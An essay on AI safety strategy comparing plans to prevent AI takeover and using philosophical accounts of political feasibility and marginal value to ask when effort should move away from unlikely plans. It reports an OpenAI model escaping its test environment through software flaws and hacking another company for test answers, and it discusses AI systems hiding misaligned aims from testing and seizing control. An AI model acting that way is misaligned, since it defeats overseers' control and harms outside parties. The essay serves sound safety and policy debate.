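# Realism in AI safety plans: when to redirect effort away from plans judged unlikely to succeed

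## Safety plans, and what it means to redirect effort

A safety plan is a course of action for preventing a catastrophe from advanced AI, with an explanation of how it would work. People who agree that the danger is real often disagree about which plans deserve work. For example, someone with a year to spend on the problem could campaign for an international halt to the development of more capable AI. A halt would help greatly, but governments may never accept it. Or she could spend the year making systems somewhat safer at an AI company that will keep developing them with or without her.

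Redirecting effort means moving people, money or attention from one plan to another. For example, a friend might tell someone campaigning for a halt to AI development that a halt is unrealistic and that she should join an AI company instead. Funders and whole organisations face the same choice. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, an essay replying to the physicist Max Tegmark, describes the choice for the whole field. Plan 1 is to get countries to stop the race to superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Plan 2 is to make the arrival of superintelligence go well even if the race continues. Tegmark had asked his readers which side they were on. The essay answers that the plans do not oppose each other, and that people who work on Plan 2 usually have good reason to support Plan 1 as well.

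### The risk, and why people disagree about its size

Engineers create a modern AI system by running a training process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers. Nobody can yet inspect those numbers and say with confidence what the system will do in a situation unlike its training, or edit them by hand to install a particular goal. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that a sufficiently capable system could pursue aims its makers never intended and permanently take control from humans. Human extinction could follow, either because the system acted to stop people from building a competitor or as a side effect of its other aims. Researchers call the mismatch between a system's aims and those its makers intended misalignment. Takeover risk is the probability that AI systems seize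 control from humans.

Smaller failures of control have already happened. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, discusses one in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. An OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment, then hacked another company to look for the test's answers. Because the hacking was aimed at a better score rather than at power, the case is better evidence that developers lack full control than that AI systems will try to rule.

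Estimates of the risk vary widely. Scher and colleagues start from a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. They also cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. Others think the concern is misplaced. One commenter on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, regards AI as a normal technology and listed what would change that view, such as economic growth from AI above 10% a year or unemployment from AI above 20%.

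The dispute is partly about whether machines far more able than people are coming soon, and partly about whether developers would notice a dangerous system in time. Kokotajlo worries that a clever system with bad aims would hide them until it no longer had to, so ordinary testing would miss the failures that matter most. More hopeful researchers point out that current models seem to understand and accept correction fairly well, and ask why developers could not stop at a level of ability where this still holds. Whether they could depends largely on how fast ability grows, because a sudden jump would leave no chance to stop there.

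Even close collaborators can disagree widely about risk. Six people wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026 in which governments slow AI down. They also considered a worse case, in which a leading company slows for only a few months. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultancy's guide to the scenario, reports that Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen put the takeover risk in that case at roughly 70%, while their co-author Ryan Greenblatt put it at about 20%. They had worked through the same material, so the gap probably reflects different judgements of how hard the technical problem is more than different information.

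### A ladder of plans

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) arranges plans by how much political will each needs. Less political will means less lead time, the period in which developers can work on safety before competition forces them to move ahead.

| Plan | Who must act | Support it needs | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The leading governments, together | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
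| B | The US government | Will in one government to secure a lead and use it for safety | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | Managers who will spend the company's lead on safety | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company | Little beyond some staff and computing power | Whatever the team can fit in while development continues |

Under Plan A, capabilities grow slowly and in a controlled way while safety research gets heavy investment. Plan C is much more hurried. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* says Plan C assumes that a responsible company is ahead and that its leaders will make major sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months. The company then uses its short lead to reach a point where it can hand the remaining work to AI systems, though Greenblatt expects this handoff to be rough.

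Plan D resembles a situation that Shlegeris (2025) described some months earlier in *Ten people on the inside*. In it, ten people at an AI company are seriously worried about misalignment, but the company as a whole is not. Anything they do has to be cheap, use little computing power and cause colleagues little trouble, or the company will undo it. They can collect evidence of danger, add simple safeguards and do research on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the aims their makers intend. Shlegeris thinks such a group could still reduce the risk substantially, and wants outside researchers to prepare techniques that would work within these limits. If the person with a year to give chooses the company, this is the work she could do.

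Greenblatt adds a Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort and the most useful work is to build political will. His estimates of takeover risk rise from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E.

The time in the last column matters because safety work may not go smoothly. Kokotajlo expects developers to need several halts on the way to superintelligence to reassess and perhaps restart training with a different design, which would take more than a few months. If the problem turns out to be easy instead, the upper rungs lose much of their advantage over the lower ones. This is one reason people who disagree about the risk also disagree about where to work.

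The lower rungs can also serve as fallback plans, which people will turn to if their preferred plan fails. Work on a fallback plan usually has to begin before anyone knows whether it will be needed. If treaty talks collapse in the year a company builds a dangerous system, the ten worried employees can use only the techniques that already exist.

### Two detailed versions of the top rung

Two groups have written plans that could fit Greenblatt's Plan A category. The AI Futures Project calls its own Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction, though "plausible enough to aim for". In its scenario, an American president proposes to China that the two countries regulate AI jointly. China accepts, partly because it has similar fears and partly because it is behind and would benefit from enforced parity.

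Because neither country trusts the other, the deal relies on controlling hardware. Training a leading model takes vast numbers of specialised chips. Only a few factories make these chips, and most of them are in very large data centres. The two governments take control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them into data centres that the other side can audit. Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. AI capabilities then rise within a limit that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as able as the best human experts, keep those systems under guard and set them to work on alignment. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, or later if alignment is still unsolved.

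Alexander also explains why the scenario does not allow fifty years. Arms control agreements tend to lapse, as New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, did in 2026. A secret project running on the untraced chips might gain a decisive advantage after more than a decade. As training gets cheaper, small groups could eventually build dangerous systems on hardware that inspectors would not find.

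The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is stricter. It would stop capabilities from advancing, potentially for decades. It prohibits training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. The upper limit is about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, so systems trained with more operations than the limit allows already existed when MIRI published the draft in November 2025. People could go on using those systems. Anyone with more than 16 top-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The agreement also bans research into more efficient training methods, since these would let developers advance capabilities within the limit on operations. The halt might end once alignment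 researchers had a years-long record of success.

MIRI insists on worldwide enforcement because it thinks anything narrower would gain little time. It estimates that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that an American–Chinese deal without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. The AI Futures Project shares much of this reasoning but doubts that a complete halt would hold for long enough. It still considers the question open, and in the discussion after the scenario's release, one of its authors said that a full shutdown "might even be better than Plan A".

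Both groups know that governments are not ready. Scher and colleagues say that the political will does not exist, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding stronger terms as support grows. Some support has appeared since. For example, Hamamoto reports that in a July 2026 letter, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies called for pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities without halting it.

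The AI Futures Project uses the same letters as Greenblatt for its plans, but not always with the same meanings. Greenblatt's Plan D is a few worried staff at an indifferent company, whereas the AI Futures Project's Plan D is the AI race continuing at nearly full speed. Its Plan B includes sabotaging Chinese AI projects. Its Plan C, in which the leading company uses part of its lead to work on safety, is close to Greenblatt's.

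### Four verdicts on a plan

The friend who called the halt unrealistic might have meant any of four things:

- The plan will probably fail.
- More effort on it is not worthwhile.
- I should work on something else.
- I should persuade others to leave it.

No statement in this list proves the next, though people often reason as if it did. Three further terms help to show why. A plan's importance is how much good its success would do, which for these plans mostly means how much takeover risk it would remove. Its tractability is how much progress extra effort would produce. This differs from the chance of complete success, because a campaign that never wins a halt may still win inspections or better reporting by companies. Its marginal value is how much good the next unit of effort would do, given what others already do.

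Suppose a campaign for a halt has ten staff and a 5% chance of success. An eleventh person who could raise the chance to 6% might do more good there than anywhere else, given what a halt could prevent, so more effort may well be worthwhile. Now suppose the campaign already has all the people it can use. The lawyer who drafts its treaty text should still stay, because no one else there can do her job and the campaign would lose more than a company would gain if she left. But anyone could replace the campaign's engineer, and few people could do what he would do at a company. He should work on something else, though he has no reason to persuade the lawyer to leave with him.

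Real disputes have the same structure. The 80,000 Hours interview gives a 5–20% chance that something like the AI Futures Project's Plan A will happen, and Hamamoto takes a range of 3–15% from the project's own comparison of plans. On either estimate, the project expects Plan A not to happen, yet it spent most of a year on the plan. Kokotajlo defended this in Axios' *First look* (2026), saying it is "still good to recommend what would actually be good", even to an audience that will probably not listen. His argument supports stating the plan publicly but does not settle how many people should work on it.

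Greenblatt concluded in 2025 that effort should go mainly to Plans C and D, where company staff and leaders matter most. Nine months later, he was one of the six people who wrote *AI 2040*. He may have changed his mind in between, but he could also still think that most effort belongs on Plans C and D while finding that some of his own time does more good on Plan A.

*Plan 1 and Plan 2* uses marginal value to argue in the other direction. It argues that far more money goes into making the race safer than into stopping it, so the next donation may do more good if it supports a halt, even for a donor who has more hope for safety work. The essay gives no figures for the imbalance, and the argument holds only if the campaign can use the money well. But this is the right kind of argument for a claim about where effort should go. Even a well-founded forecast that governments will refuse a halt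 supports only the first statement on the list. To advise the engineer to leave, his friend must also know what he adds now and what he would add elsewhere. She would need to know the same about the lawyer and the other eight before advising everyone to leave, as well as what would remain of the campaign without them.

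## What it means to call a plan unrealistic

Someone who calls a halt to AI development unrealistic is making a claim about its feasibility, that is, about whether particular people could bring it about if they tried, or how likely they would be to succeed. Such claims are often vague. In *On the notion of political feasibility*, Majone (1975) observed that analysts can explain economic or technical feasibility by pointing to particular constraints, but generally use "political feasibility" much less precisely. Philosophers have since developed more exact accounts, mostly with justice and poverty in mind, but their distinctions apply equally well to AI safety plans.

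### Hard and soft constraints

*Political Feasibility* (Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, 2012) proposes two tests. The first has a yes-or-no answer. An outcome is infeasible for someone if bringing it about would conflict with a hard constraint, which is a limit she cannot breach. Under the second test, an outcome is more feasible the more likely she would be to achieve it if she tried, given the soft constraints she faces. Soft constraints apply to some degree and vary with circumstances (Hamlin, 2017, *Feasibility Four Ways*).

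Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, gives examples of hard and soft constraints. Hard constraints include the laws of logic and nature. No government could give every citizen more than the average income, which would be a contradiction. Some hard constraints hold only for certain people or at certain times. For example, a builder cannot spend more money than she could earn, borrow or steal. The main soft constraints are a society's economy, institutions and culture, and the motives of other people. A party can win support for socialist reforms in a capitalist country, but the existing economy and people's attachment to it make success less likely.

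An international pause, in which every country stops developing more capable AI, would break no law of logic or nature. Governments can close data centres, and companies can stop training new systems. A pause is therefore almost certainly possible in the strict sense, and the useful question is how feasible it is.

Lawford-Smith takes the same view of politics in general. Under her yes-or-no test, an outcome O is feasible if someone could take an action A for which

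P(O | A) > 0,

where the vertical bar means "given". Nearly every political proposal passes. Her measure of degree is the probability of O given the best available action, the one that gives O its greatest chance. Someone who wants to break a window could stare at it or throw a brick at it, and only the brick is a fair test of whether she could break it.

*The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* (Silva, 2019) responds to the political philosopher David Wiens, who doubts the distinction between hard and soft constraints. Wiens argues that money, institutions and motivation are all finite, so there are hard limits on what people can do with them. He adds that people cannot judge goals one at a time, because goals compete for the same resources. Silva replies that some financial limits can be hard while others are soft. Silva also thinks a cook can sensibly ask whether she could bake a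 chocolate cake before asking whether she could also make every other dish she likes. The competition matters when she decides what to cook. Similarly, a campaign for a pause and a company's safety programme may each be feasible for the same twenty people, who could not staff both. Having to choose between the plans does not make either one unrealistic.

### The chance of success if people try

Brennan and Southwood (2007) argue in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude* that an action can be feasible even if it is unlikely to happen. They suggest that feasibility is a "reasonable probability of success conditional upon trying". In one example, a father is too lazy to watch his daughter's hockey game on Saturday morning and will almost certainly stay in bed with the newspaper. Going is still feasible, because nothing prevents him and it would be neither difficult nor burdensome. It is unlikely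 only because he is unlikely to try. By contrast, a brain operation is infeasible for someone with no medical training, who would almost certainly fail however hard he tried.

In symbols, feasibility depends on P(success | the agents try), whereas a forecast gives P(success). If the outcome cannot happen unless the agents try, the two are related as follows:

P(success) = P(the agents try) × P(success | the agents try)

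The same forecast can describe very different situations. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the American and Chinese governments both try to arrange a pause, and a 60% chance that they succeed if they try. The overall chance of a pause is then 3%. It would also be 3% if the governments were 60% likely to try but only 5% likely to succeed, perhaps because inspectors could not find hidden chips. Supporters of a pause would need to persuade the governments in the first case, but if weak inspection is the obstacle, they would need better inspection methods, and further persuasion would gain little. The estimates for the AI Futures Project's Plan A are overall forecasts, so they do not show which obstacle is larger.

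P(success | they try) is easy to misread as the chance that governments would succeed if they tried tomorrow. Governments might be most likely to try after an AI disaster had frightened them, and frightened governments would probably enforce a pause more firmly. The conditional probability would then be higher than their chance of success tomorrow. Lawford-Smith acknowledges that decision theorists have had trouble with conditionals, and is willing to ask instead what would happen if the agents tried, which is the better question for someone advising a government today.

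People also call plans unrealistic because they would be exhausting or expensive. Lawford-Smith thinks this confuses what is hard with what is infeasible. A man who stages his wife's favourite opera to save their marriage may need all his time and money to do it, but he can do it. Doubling one's money by betting on black at a casino takes no effort, but the bet fails slightly more than half the time. By the same reasoning, the cost of leaving data centres idle matters more to whether governments would want to pause, and whether they should, than to whether they could. Lawford-Smith does, however, count how long the outcome would last as part of feasibility. If a plan needs a ten-year pause, governments that could manage only one year could not carry it out.

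### When people cannot bring themselves to try

On the conditional account, a plan's feasibility doesn't depend on whether anyone will try it. Wiens objects in *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* that the account therefore misses the many ordinary judgements about obstacles that stop people from trying. For example, a president might believe that the world needs a pause but never propose one because she cannot face her donors' anger, even though she would probably succeed if she tried. Her aides might reasonably call the plan infeasible, but on the conditional account it is feasible for her.

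Lawford-Smith makes an exception for severe addictions, phobias and similar conditions, since someone with such a condition would fail even if they tried. She leaves milder reluctance out of the assessment on moral grounds, because if unwillingness made an action infeasible, people could escape their obligations by being unwilling.

Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, defends this position at length. He is arguing against the idea that a theory of justice must be false if human nature will always prevent people from living up to it. His argument has six steps:

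1. If people cannot do something, they are not obliged to do it. Estlund grants this for the sake of argument.
2. A person can do something if she would tend to succeed were she to try and not give up.
3. People often fail to do things that they would manage easily if they tried. So "they won't" does not imply "they can't".
4. Someone may even be unable to make herself try, although she would succeed if she did. So "they can't bring themselves to do it" does not imply "they can't do it".
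5. This kind of inability does not excuse one person, and it is no better as an excuse when everyone shares it.
6. Therefore people may be obliged to do things that they will never do.

Estlund supports the fourth step with the case of Bill, who dumps his household rubbish by the side of the road. Bill has no illness or compulsion, but he is too selfish to make himself dispose of the rubbish properly. It would be silly for him to claim that his selfishness frees him from the duty to do so. For the fifth step, Estlund imagines a line of people behind Bill, each with the same excuse. The excuse fails for each of them too, even if the line contains all of humanity.

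The fourth step depends heavily on the definition of "can" in the second. If "can" required being able to make oneself try, Bill could not stop dumping, and Estlund would have to excuse him or give up the first step. Estlund takes this as a reason to prefer his own definition. Wiens has challenged him on this point, and Estlund (2015) responded in *Reply to Wiens*. Southwood, in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, argues that Estlund's objection fails, but that the way it fails gives Estlund the resources for a different objection.

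If Estlund is right, governments may have a duty to pause AI development even if they never will. But a planner has to take into account how other people will behave, and a plan that relies on unwilling governments will not protect anyone. Estlund agrees, calling an institutional proposal "worthless" if it ignores how people will actually tend to behave. In *Precis of Utopophobia* (2020), he repeats that he is defending principles of justice, not practical proposals.

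Estlund illustrates the difference with an economic scheme devised by the political theorist Joseph Carens, in which everyone works to earn as much as possible even though the state then equalises all incomes. A society might have a duty to set up this scheme and comply with it, but still be wrong to set it up if people will not comply. Estlund compares this to the case of Professor Procrastinate, who ought to agree to review a book and then write the review, but who would never write it if he agreed. So if a campaigner is told that governments will not agree to a pause, and she answers that they could if they wanted to, she may be right about their duty, but she has not given a reason to expect a pause.

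### Success by luck

*"Actual" Does Not Imply "Feasible"* (Southwood and Wiens, 2016) argues that something people achieved may not have been feasible, because people sometimes achieve things by a fluke. The paper therefore rejects an inference that supporters of ambitious plans often draw from history. They argue that ending the slave trade must have been feasible all along because it happened, even though many people once thought it infeasible, and that proposals that look hopeless now may be feasible too.

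On one definition, an outcome is a fluke if it fails to happen in a sufficiently high proportion of the possible situations that fit a description of the circumstances. In March 1944 Nicholas Alkemade, a British air gunner whose parachute was unusable, jumped from a burning bomber at about 18,000 feet. Pine trees and snow cushioned his fall, and he sprained a leg. Had the conditions been slightly different, he would almost certainly have died, so his survival does not show that surviving such a fall was feasible.

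Lawford-Smith's yes-or-no test wrongly counts very unlikely outcomes as feasible, because any probability above zero is enough to pass. Southwood and Wiens imagine a mining company that needs $10 billion by early next week to avoid bankruptcy and whose only remaining option is a lottery ticket. By her test, avoiding bankruptcy is feasible. Lawford-Smith could reply that she prefers to measure degrees of feasibility, and that here the degree is close to zero. Brennan and Southwood's definition also avoids the problem, because it requires a reasonable probability of success, which a lottery ticket does not provide. But Brennan and Southwood do not say how high a reasonable probability must be, so two people could accept the definition, agree that a pause has a 5% chance of success if governments try, and still disagree about whether it is feasible.

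Southwood and Wiens argue that the success of the campaign to end the slave trade does not settle whether it was a fluke. A historian would have to examine whether abolition would still have come about if events had gone slightly differently. Someone who cites an arms treaty as a precedent for an AI pause has to examine the treaty in the same way. She should also be clear about what outcome she has in mind. Southwood and Wiens describe a professor with one brilliant student and several hopeless ones. It would be a fluke if a particular hopeless student got a job in a top department, but not if one of the professor's students did. Similarly, it might take a fluke for governments to adopt a particular draft treaty, but not for them to reach some agreement that slows AI down.

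### Feasible for whom, and by when

Lawford-Smith argues that an outcome may be feasible for one agent and infeasible for another. For example, one person cannot pick all the grapes in a vineyard before they spoil, but a fruit-pickers' union could. Silva makes the same point about American healthcare reform. The president and Congress can enact a bill themselves, whereas a small group of volunteers would first have to persuade many voters and politicians.

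The difference arises because, on the conditional account, an agent's own reluctance does not make an action less feasible, but other people's reluctance does. For example, Lawford-Smith says it is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to let North Koreans leave, but not very feasible for Australia to take them in, because Australia would need him to let them go.

For example, suppose a campaign group is already working for a pause. With the campaign under way, the US government has a 15% chance of proposing a pause. If it does, China has a one-in-three chance of accepting, and if China accepts, the two governments have a 60% chance of succeeding. Assume that a pause can't happen any other way.

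| Who tries | What is still uncertain | Chance of a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Both governments | Whether they can carry it out | 60% |
| The US government | Whether China accepts, and whether they can carry it out | 20% |
| The campaign group | All of this, and whether the US government proposes it | 3% |

On these invented numbers, a pause is feasible for the two governments acting together and nearly infeasible for the campaign group. An official who calls it feasible and a campaigner who calls it a long shot could both be right. The campaign group is already trying, so its chance of success is the same as the overall forecast.

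The 60% figure describes what two rival governments could do as partners. If they have never discussed a pause, that partnership does not exist until they open negotiations, so the figure should be treated with caution. Lawford-Smith treats a group as an agent only if its members have some way of deciding together. She does not want to call worldwide carbon neutrality feasible just because every country could take steps towards it, since each country's success depends on what the others do. Zofia Stemplowska argues in *Feasibility* that some collective requirements only seem feasible.

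Opening negotiations would be one way to make a pause more feasible later. MIRI's suggestion that governments start with transparency and confidence-building measures follows this approach. Similarly, someone who speaks no Portuguese can enrol in a class today and speak it in a few years. Lawford-Smith points out that people can wear down soft constraints in the same way, for example through education that gradually changes a culture. Research can also make more things feasible. Hamlin notes that the laws of nature always allowed space flight, but people in the early twentieth century did not know enough to achieve it. Research uses resources that could have gone elsewhere, so widening later options may mean giving up something now.

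Lawford-Smith warns against taking this too far. Almost any outcome could follow from some chain of actions, but if each action depends on another person's choice, the outcome may still be very unlikely.

Options can also disappear, so a claim that a plan is feasible should specify who could carry it out and when. The mining company in Southwood and Wiens's example may have had several reasonable ways to avoid bankruptcy before only the lottery remained. Scott Alexander similarly worries that as training gets cheaper, governments may become unable to enforce a pause that they could enforce now.

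### Four meanings of "an international AI pause is unrealistic"

Someone who says that an international AI pause is unrealistic may mean that inspectors could not verify it. This is a claim about the chance of success if governments try. Trial inspections in which one team hides chips and another searches for them would be good evidence. So would comparing chip factories' sales records with the chips that inspectors can locate. A longer pause requires better inspections. If Alexander is right that untraced chips would become a serious danger only after more than a decade, the same inspections could be adequate for a five-year pause but too weak for a fifty-year one.

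Perhaps more often, the speaker means that governments will not agree. That is a claim about how likely they are to try, so inspection trials are only indirect evidence for or against it. Better evidence is what leaders propose, vote for and sign, and what they have given up in past agreements with rivals they distrusted. Their speeches are weaker evidence because they commit them to little. Successful trial inspections could change the mind of a government that refuses because it expects its rival to cheat, but probably not one that refuses because it wants to build superintelligence first.

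A critic talking to a campaigner may instead mean that people like her have too little influence. The relevant evidence is what campaigns have achieved, such as whether officials who met campaigners changed their positions more than similar officials who did not. The amount of influence will differ between a student group and a president's adviser. MIRI admits that the political will for its agreement does not yet exist, but this is evidence about governments today, and much weaker evidence about whether campaigners could change them.

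Finally, the speaker may think there is too little time. She would need to estimate how long governments would take to negotiate a deal, trace the chips and train inspectors, and compare that with how soon dangerous systems will arrive. Earlier treaties give some idea of how long negotiations take, though governments might move faster after a disaster. Forecasts of AI progress matter at least as much. Two people could agree that a pause would take six years to arrange but disagree about whether it is realistic, because one expects superintelligence in three years and the other in twenty.

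The campaigner should therefore ask which of these her friend means. If the friend doubts verification, she should become more hopeful when inspectors find the hidden chips in a trial. If she doubts that campaigners can influence a government, the same trial should barely change her mind, and examples of officials who changed their position because of a campaign would help more.

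## Weighing a plan's chances against its importance

People usually weigh a plan's chances against its importance by multiplying its probability of success by the value of succeeding. This stops them from rejecting an important plan only because it is unlikely to succeed. But the result is a poor guide for someone deciding how to spend the next year, because it includes value that would be achieved without her.

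Take the campaign whose chance of success one more person could raise from 5% to 6%, and compare it with another that would prevent as much harm and has a 90% chance whether or not she joins. If she multiplies chances by value, the second campaign looks at least 15 times better, yet she would achieve nothing there. She should multiply by the change in probability instead:

value of her effort = [P(success with her) − P(success without her)] × value of success

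If a campaign could succeed partly, she can repeat the calculation for each possible result and add them up.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

People rarely know how much they would change a plan's chances. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician then at Oxford, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours split the question into three parts that are easier to estimate. The good done by one extra person is importance × tractability × neglectedness, where:

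- importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person

Multiplying the three cancels "percentage of the problem solved" and "percentage increase in resources", leaving good done per extra person.

For example, suppose that solving a problem completely would cut takeover risk by 20 percentage points, so that each 1% of it solved cuts the risk by 0.2 points. Suppose also that 1% more resources would solve another 0.05% of the problem. If 50 people work on it, one more person adds 2% to the resources, which solves another 0.1% of the problem and cuts the risk by 0.02 points. If 500 people work on it, one more person adds only 0.2% and reduces the risk by a tenth as much.

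Figures for neglectedness are sometimes available. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, estimated in 2025 that AI governance in the United States had the equivalent of about 203 full-time researchers and 56 full-time advocates. One more advocate would therefore increase advocacy by 1.8%, while one more researcher would increase research by 0.5%. If a 1% increase in either would do equal good, an additional advocate would do about 3.6 times as much good as an additional researcher.

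The proviso matters because people sometimes treat neglectedness as a merit in itself. A problem may be neglected because nobody can make progress on it, in which case its tractability, and therefore the product, is close to zero. The formula also works better for small additions of effort than for large ones, because tractability changes as a field grows.

### Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk

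Greenblatt's ladder of plans allows a rough comparison between campaigning for a treaty and making AI companies safer while the race continues. In 2025 Greenblatt put takeover risk at 7% under Plan A, the international agreement, and about 45% under Plan D, the small team inside a company. Since nobody knows which plan the world will end up with, the total risk is an average, weighted by how likely each plan is:

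total risk = P(A) × risk under A + P(B) × risk under B + … + P(E) × risk under E

People can lower this total by making a safer plan more likely or by making one of the plans safer. Suppose a campaign moves one percentage point of probability from Plan D, where the risk is 45%, to Plan A, where it is 7%. The total falls by 0.01 × 38 = 0.38 percentage points. Suppose instead that Plan D is 60% likely and a safety team lowers the risk within it from 45% to 44%. The total falls by 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 percentage points.

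Greenblatt has since become less optimistic about Plan A. In his figures for *AI 2040*, the risk is about 19% under Plan A and still about 45% under Plan D, so the gain from the campaign is smaller.

| | 2025 figures | Revised figures |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign moves one point of probability from D to A | 0.38 points | 0.26 points |
| Safety team lowers risk within D by one point | 0.60 points | 0.60 points |
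| Campaign is the better buy if it costs less than | 63% of the safety team's cost | 43% of the safety team's cost |

At equal cost, then, the safety team does more good. The campaign would do more good only if the safety team's one-point improvement cost more than about 1.6 times as much as the campaign's on the 2025 figures, or 2.3 times as much on the revised ones. The ranking also depends on the assumed 60% chance that Plan D is our situation. If that chance were below 38%, the campaign would do more good at equal cost on the 2025 figures.

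Hamamoto's guide gives Greenblatt's risk estimate as about 20% for a case much like Plan C, in which a leading company slows for a few months. If that estimate is comparable to the revised figures, moving a point of probability from Plan D to Plan C would cut total risk by 0.25 points, almost as much as moving it to Plan A, and would require only the managers of one company to change their minds. The estimates may not be comparable, since they depend on assumptions about how well people would carry out each plan. But a small gap in risk between Plans A and C would support Greenblatt's 2025 conclusion that most effort should go to Plans C and D.

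Both efforts could have benefits that the table leaves out. A method developed for Plan D to detect deceptive AI systems might be just as useful to inspectors under Plan A. A campaign that never gets a treaty might still persuade a company to slow down.

Even a short delay can also be worth as much as one researcher's own work, because everyone working on safety gets the extra time. Suppose a researcher expects powerful AI in ten years, and 500 people work on safety. If she spends the ten years on research, she contributes ten researcher-years. If she instead delayed powerful AI by *m* years, she would add 500 × *m* researcher-years, so a delay of 0.02 years, or about a week, would match her own research. Few people could delay AI by even a week, and some campaigning might backfire. The calculation also treats all years of research as equal, although researchers might learn more from a few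 months with very advanced systems than from years with today's.

### How the starting point affects the gain

Raising a plan's chance of success by one percentage point is harder from some starting points than from others. For example, a canvasser who can win over a thousand voters may decide a close election, but the same work will almost certainly not change the result in a seat that her party always loses by twenty thousand votes.

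The logistic success curve is a simple model of this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, used the term in a 2017 dialogue about computer security. The model measures a project's position in log-odds, *x*, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The probability of success is then

P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>)

Plotted against log-odds, probability follows an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. A small push of size *d* in log-odds raises the probability P by about *d* × P × (1 − P). The increase is largest when P is 50%.

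| Chance of success before the push | Gain from a push of 0.1 in log-odds |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 points |
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 50% | 2.5 points |
| 90% | 0.9 points |
| 99% | 0.1 points |

A push on a plan with a 1% chance of success therefore does as much good as a push on a plan with a 50% chance only if each percentage point gained is worth about 24 times as much. Some long shots meet this condition, but many do not.

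The 80,000 Hours interview gave Plan A about a 5–20% chance. A push of 0.1 in that range raises the chance by 0.5 to 1.6 points. If all of that probability comes from Plan D, total risk falls by 0.2 to 0.6 points on Greenblatt's 2025 figures. An equal push towards safety within Plan D starts near the middle of the curve, at a 55% chance of avoiding takeover. It lowers the risk there by about 2.5 points, or 1.5 points of total risk if Plan D has a 60% chance of being our situation. Measured this way, safety work has a larger advantage than in the first comparison. But a push of 0.1 may take much less effort in politics than in research, particularly if few people have tried, so the comparison also needs an estimate of the effort each push requires.

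People who look only at the next step can also misread the curve. Getting from 1% to 50% takes 46 pushes of 0.1. The first adds a tenth of a percentage point, the last adds 2.5, and the average is a little over one. Someone who can make only one push would do better elsewhere. A funder who can pay for all 46 should consider the average, because the early pushes make the later ones valuable.

### Efforts that need enough people

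Some efforts achieve nothing until they reach a certain size. A petition that needs 100,000 signatures to force a vote fails with 99,999. Similarly, a pause among the leading AI companies may be worth little if one of them refuses to join.

Suppose a treaty campaign needs 20 staff before it can do anything useful, and has ten. Ten more people would make the campaign work, but an eleventh person joining alone would add nothing, so marginal reasoning appears to rule out joining. The ten should instead divide the value of all of them joining by ten, and compare the result with what each could do elsewhere. Each can avoid the risk of wasting a year by pledging to join only if nine others make the same pledge.

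The AI Futures Project uses similar reasoning. It declines to advocate a plan it considers only the lesser evil, and says of the better one, "If enough people do likewise, it can happen." This is true of almost any political goal, so it is a reason to find out how many people would be enough and how many are likely to join. If a plan needs half the staff of every AI company and is likely to get a tenth, it does not help that the others would join if enough people did.

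Usually nobody knows where the threshold is, which makes the problem less severe. Suppose a campaign might need anywhere from one to 100 supporters in a legislature, and every number is equally likely. Each new supporter then has a 1% chance of being the one who brings the campaign to its threshold, so the fifth is worth as much in expectation as the ninety-fifth. Support for slowing AI is probably more like this than like the petition, because no rule fixes how much support a president needs before proposing a deal to China.

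### The case for long shots

In his 2016 essay *Hits-based Giving*, Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that a funder should be willing to back projects that will probably fail. He was open to grants with a more than 90% chance of failure if their expected value was high enough. He compared this with venture capital, where the returns from a few very successful companies cover the losses on the rest. His philanthropic examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's funding of the research that led to the contraceptive pill.

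Suppose a funder spends $1 million on each of 20 independent projects, and each has a 5% chance of doing $40 million worth of good. The expected benefit is $40 million for $20 million spent. There is a 36% chance that every project fails, but a funder who required each project to be likely to succeed would have funded none of them.

A grant-maker can make up for failed grants with successful ones, but the world develops superintelligence only once, and no later success would compensate for an AI takeover. A long shot can still be the best use of one more person's time. But if everyone works on the same long shot and it fails, no other plan will be ready.

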